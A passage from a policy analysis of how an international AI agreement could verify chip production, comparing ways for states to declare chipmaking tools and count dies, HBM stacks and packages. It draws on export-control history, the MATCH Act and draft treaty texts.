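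Both drafts define chipmaking equipment as anything used to make, test, assemble or package AI chips. Their examples are lithography, deposition, etch, metrology, test and advanced packaging tools. A complete list would go in an annex, but neither draft includes one. The articles on chip production also don't require states to list the machines they already own. The drafts are much stricter about chips. States would have 120 days to submit a register of their larger chip clusters, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. The monitoring body would approve and track each sale or transfer of chipmaking machines, so it would have good records of new tools but would know about older ones only from visits to fabs.

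The rules on sales have a gap because they define equipment by its use. Members would need approval to sell each other equipment for AI chips, but not for other advanced chips, which the drafts define as 28 nm or finer. Many etchers can work on both 28 nm and 7 nm wafers, so a member could buy etchers for a line that makes phone chips and later move them to an AI chip line. An annex that listed machines by what they can do would close the gap but cover far more sales.

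The commentary on the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests starting with HBM production, logic dies and later steps such as packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV scanners. It bases this on "existing bottlenecks" but gives no capacity figures. It also notes how few companies and plants make each part, which shows that monitoring is practical but not that the chosen steps limit output. It expects inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large amount of HBM, but Huawei's 950PR probably has none.

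MIRI's version caps yearly chip production, which is meant to let states replace old chips but not build a stockpile before they withdraw. The governing council would at first include only the United States and China. The whole council would have to agree to any sale of chipmaking equipment between members, so either country could block the sale of even a single etcher.

### What the verification studies add

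Baker would have states declare chipmaking machines as well as chips, but does not specify which machines. He was testing whether methods from nuclear arms control could work for AI, and he calls his scheme an illustration, not a policy proposal.

Baker's checks would make almost any list more useful. Inspectors could record output with instruments on the machines or their power supply. Measured speed and running time would then replace the rated speed and assumed uptime in the ceiling formula. This matters most for etchers, whose speed depends on secret recipes. Inspectors could also track a fab's purchases of materials, check building plans for hidden rooms, and watch what leaves the site. Baker would also have inspectors present when machines are destroyed, because a state could pretend to scrap a machine and keep it.

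Wasil and colleagues propose looking for EUV scanners because an inspector who finds one knows roughly what kind of chip the fab can make. This supports using scanners to identify advanced fabs. They also suggest that the number of scanners could put a limit on estimates of a fab's output, but they don't compare scanners with other tools. They compiled their list of methods from earlier literature and informal interviews, a process they describe as unsystematic. They also propose tracking imports of key components through customs records, and note that local production could get around this.

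The June 2025 paper *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* starts from a fab's claimed capacity, which inspectors could check against any class of tool.

None of these proposals compares tool classes by how much spare capacity each leaves. The drafts come closest because they mention bottlenecks, but they describe the industry in 2025, and the scarcest component changed during that year.

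### What governments have controlled

The Dutch government has kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019, when it did not renew a licence that ASML needed to ship one. Most other controls date from after October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted 11 types of tool. It also began requiring a licence for any American tool going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. It defined these as logic chips of the 16 or 14 nm generation or finer, DRAM with a half-pitch (half the spacing between lines) of 18 nm or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

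| In force | Government | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | EUV scanners |
| October 2022 | United States | 11 types of tool, and any American tool for advanced Chinese fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for heat treatment, 1 for inspection |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | the better immersion scanners and some deposition tools |
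| November 2023 | United States | more etch, deposition and lithography tools |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of tool, 3 types of software, and HBM |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | more measuring and inspection tools |

The December 2024 rule was the first of these to cover a part of an AI chip as well as the machines that make it. It restricts stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that deliver more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre of package. The H100's stacks deliver about 6, and phone memory falls far below the limit. The rule exempts HBM that a company has already packaged with a processor, because separate rules cover finished chips. Intermediaries that attached HBM to non-functional chips before shipping it to China were probably exploiting this exemption.

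The *MATCH Act* (2026), short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, is a U.S. House of Representatives bill that would restrict exports of certain chipmaking equipment "and components therefor". According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill names five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington would extend its rules to more foreign-made tools that depend on American technology. An amendment removed cryogenic (very cold) etching tools from the bill's country-wide ban, leaving only immersion scanners under that ban.

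The MATCH Act was introduced in the House on 2 April 2026 and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks' office, predicted that the act would be part of the Senate's yearly defence bill. By early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

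Negotiators also weakened the bill's rule on maintenance. Earlier provisions would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted scanners already in China, but the newer text would let them do so with American permission.

### Why a list for denying tools makes a poor list for counting them

An export control can work by withholding a single machine if the buyer needs it and can't get it elsewhere. Once Chinese companies such as AMEC sell good enough etchers, a ban on American ones loses much of its value, but a treaty inspector would then need etchers on the list of declared tools.

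A technical limit can suit export controls but not a declaration. The Dutch rule of 2023 covered immersion scanners that align one layer with another to within 1.5 nm, which left out two older models. The Dutch government took over licensing of those models in September 2024. Export controls can start with the best machines and add others later. But a count that copied the 2023 rule would have missed machines capable of 7 nm work, because the older scanners can also do multipatterning.

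Export controls mostly cover future sales, but a treaty's count has to start with the machines already installed. China bought most of its immersion scanners before the strictest rules existed. American rules also depend on what a fab makes, which a government can change. A fab that makes 28 nm chips may be allowed to buy a tool that a 7 nm fab cannot, but a treaty has to count the tool in both places.

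Some controlled tools matter little for AI chips. The 2022 rule's threshold for flash memory makes sense if the aim is to hold back the Chinese chip industry as a whole, but an AI chip contains no flash memory. The amendment on cryogenic etching covers a tool that flash makers need more than other chipmakers do.

American export controls mainly target China, while most of the machines that a worldwide agreement would count are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan.

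How a list should treat maintenance depends on the list's purpose. An export control is more effective if ASML stops servicing machines in China, but a treaty body would want ASML's engineers to keep visiting, because their records show where each scanner is, whether the fab has upgraded it, and how heavily the fab uses it. A requirement to ask permission for servicing, like the one now in the MATCH Act, could serve both purposes if the US government shared its records with the treaty body.

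Export controls have produced technical descriptions that companies and customs officers already know how to apply, and licence applications that link machines to buyers. A treaty could use both, but the best-documented machines are those that governments tried to block from export.

### Five ways to write a declaration

This comparison uses the three tests from the first section and also considers what commercial or military information a state would have to reveal.

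| What states declare | Tightness | Coverage | Lag | Disclosure cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners only | loose in 2025 | every logic die, if the list includes immersion scanners | slow growth | low |
| One class of tool for each production route | tight if the class is right | gaps where routes mix | depends on the class | low to moderate |
| Scanners, memory tools and packaging tools | tight on the day of the report | most routes | out of date within months | moderate to high |
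| A list that changes over time | improves after each revision | can add new routes | the revision takes time | a new inventory each time |
| Dies, HBM stacks and packages | exact for declared output | any route through declared plants | very little for output, but no limit on future capacity | high |

A list of scanners only would match the drafts' definition of advanced chips fairly well if it included immersion scanners, because 28 nm fabs use them for their finest layers. It would cover processors that have no HBM, including Cerebras's wafer-sized processor, since they all need logic wafers. States would reveal little that ASML doesn't already know. The main exception would be the locations of scanners in fabs that make military chips, which a state may want to hide. The weakness is that scanners can make far more chips than AI uses. Epoch AI estimates that leading-edge logic capacity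 in 2025 was around nine times what AI chips required.

A state would declare one class of tool for each of its routes to making AI chips, choosing the class that limits output on that route. This might be HBM tools for chips like Blackwell and etch chambers for SMIC's 7 nm chips. If the state and the inspectors chose the wrong class, the ceiling on output would be too high, but it would still be valid for chips made entirely on that route, because every chip needs tools from every class. Choosing the right class requires capacity data that companies keep secret, and the limiting class can change within a year.

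A state can also combine different routes to chips. Declaring the tight classes of tools in Chinese logic and memory fabs would have missed the chips that Huawei built from foreign parts.

**Three classes together.** Declaring scanners, memory tools and packaging tools gives the lowest of three ceilings. Take the three monthly ceilings from the first section's example, and suppose that over a year the rated output of the scanners grows by 34% and packaging by 80%, as in the estimates for ASML's fleet and for TSMC's packaging. Suppose also that the state converts ordinary DRAM lines until it has five times as much HBM capacity, the full reserve in the earlier memory example. If each class grows steadily, the ceilings become:

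| Class | On the day of the report | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 100,000 | 108,000 | 134,000 |
| Packaging tools | 60,000 | 70,000 | 108,000 |
| HBM tools | 40,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Lowest of the three | 40,000 | 60,000 | 108,000 |

With yearly reports, inspectors could rely only on the figure that still holds at the end of the year. The longer list would give them 108,000, about a fifth below the 134,000 from scanners alone. With quarterly reports, it would give 60,000 instead of 108,000, a cut of almost half. How much it helps to list memory and packaging tools therefore depends heavily on how often states report. These figures assume steady growth, which is generous because a state could install a year's worth of new tools in one batch. To rule that out, inspectors would need to see orders as well as installed machines.

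This design also reveals more, because the number of stack bonders shows how much HBM a memory maker expects to sell, and the split between HBM and ordinary DRAM is one of its main business decisions. A treaty body could keep company figures secret and publish only a national total, but in a country with one HBM maker the total would be that company's figure.

### How long it takes to revise a list

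A fourth design would begin with a short list and revise it on a schedule or after a trigger. Export controls show that revision can be slow even when one government acts alone. The US Commerce Department can change its list by publishing a rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. Yet its main revisions of the October 2022 list came in October 2023 and December 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* found no substantive update between then and June 2026. During those 18 months, TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 37,500 wafers a month to roughly 100,000, judging by the year-end estimates on either side.

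Changes that many governments must agree on take longer. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. They normally revise their shared list once a year, and every member has to agree. Each government then changes its own rules. Amendments agreed at the end of 2022 reached the European Union's list in December 2023. Russia is a member, which is one reason the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made their chip controls outside the arrangement.

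Legislation takes even longer. The MATCH Act was still awaiting final passage eight months after its introduction, and the 150 days it would give allied governments would bring the total to more than a year. Supporters of the bill want controls that a later administration can't easily loosen. According to ChinaTalk, putting the controls into law would make the American position almost unchangeable, which would also make it hard to add a tool that suddenly became important.

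The treaty drafts' quicker procedure for making changes doesn't cover chipmaking equipment. The head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on AI training, the size of chip cluster that states must declare, and the boundaries of banned research. Those changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. Changes to other technical definitions, including the one for chipmaking equipment, would go through the ordinary process of proposal and approval, for which the drafts set no timetable.

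If the emergency power also covered equipment, the body could add a class of tool on the first day. States could then have 120 days to submit an inventory, the same period the drafts allow for chip clusters. Inspectors would have the data sooner than the seven to nine months it takes to get new packaging machines. But the council would have to approve the change in the first 30 days. In the book's draft, a majority of a 15-member council could do so if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. In MIRI's version, the United States or China could veto the change, and either would have a strong reason to do so if it had just started using an unlisted production route.

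A useful rule for triggering reviews of the list has to work when the listed tools have ample spare capacity as well as when they have little. Suppose the body reviewed the list whenever output exceeded 80% of the maximum that any listed class of tools could support. On Epoch AI's estimates, listing packaging tools would have triggered a review in every quarter from late 2024 to the end of 2025. But a list that contained only scanners would never have triggered one, because scanners had so much spare capacity. A rule that required a review whenever output fell below half the maximum for every listed class would have triggered one in that case, but only if states also reported their output.

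### Counting parts instead of machines

The drafts' production articles come closest to the fifth design, since they follow chips and their parts from the fab onwards. Inspectors would count logic dies after testing, HBM stacks after assembly and packages at the end of the line. This would measure actual output without assumptions about speed or yield. Based on Epoch AI's timings, counting dies would also give about 16 weeks' warning of finished chips.

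The weak point is what happens to parts that fail. To finish a million chips with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks each, a plant needs more parts than it ships:

| Share of packages that work | Logic dies lost | HBM stacks lost | Chips a state could hide by faking all the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 62,000 | 247,000 | 31,000 |
| 80% | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 250,000 |

The first yield comes from the earlier CoWoS example, and the second is Epoch AI's assumption for Huawei. A plant with poor yields could hide eight times as many chips. Inspectors would have to watch the scrap as closely as the good parts, as Baker suggests for machines.

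*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles. That treaty allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving the site and sometimes x-ray them. They only had to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. HBM would be harder to inspect. Millions of stacks would fit in a small van, so inspectors would have to count chips inside the plant. The draft's commentary also notes that a chip's appearance doesn't show what it can do, and leaves the monitoring methods to another annex.

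Companies would probably object to this design more than to a count of scanners. It would reveal each fab's yield, the number of good dies from each wafer, which SMIC and its rivals treat as a secret. A count by chip type would also show how much each of TSMC's customers was buying, months before those customers reported their sales.

Counting dies, stacks and packages would show inspectors how many chips a state has, but it wouldn't reveal or limit how quickly the state could make more. A government could run its AI chip lines slowly for years, report every die honestly, and then withdraw from the agreement and use all its machines. MIRI raises a similar concern in its commentary, which calls for stricter rules on equipment than on chips because a country might join, build up its chip industry with other members' tools, and leave.
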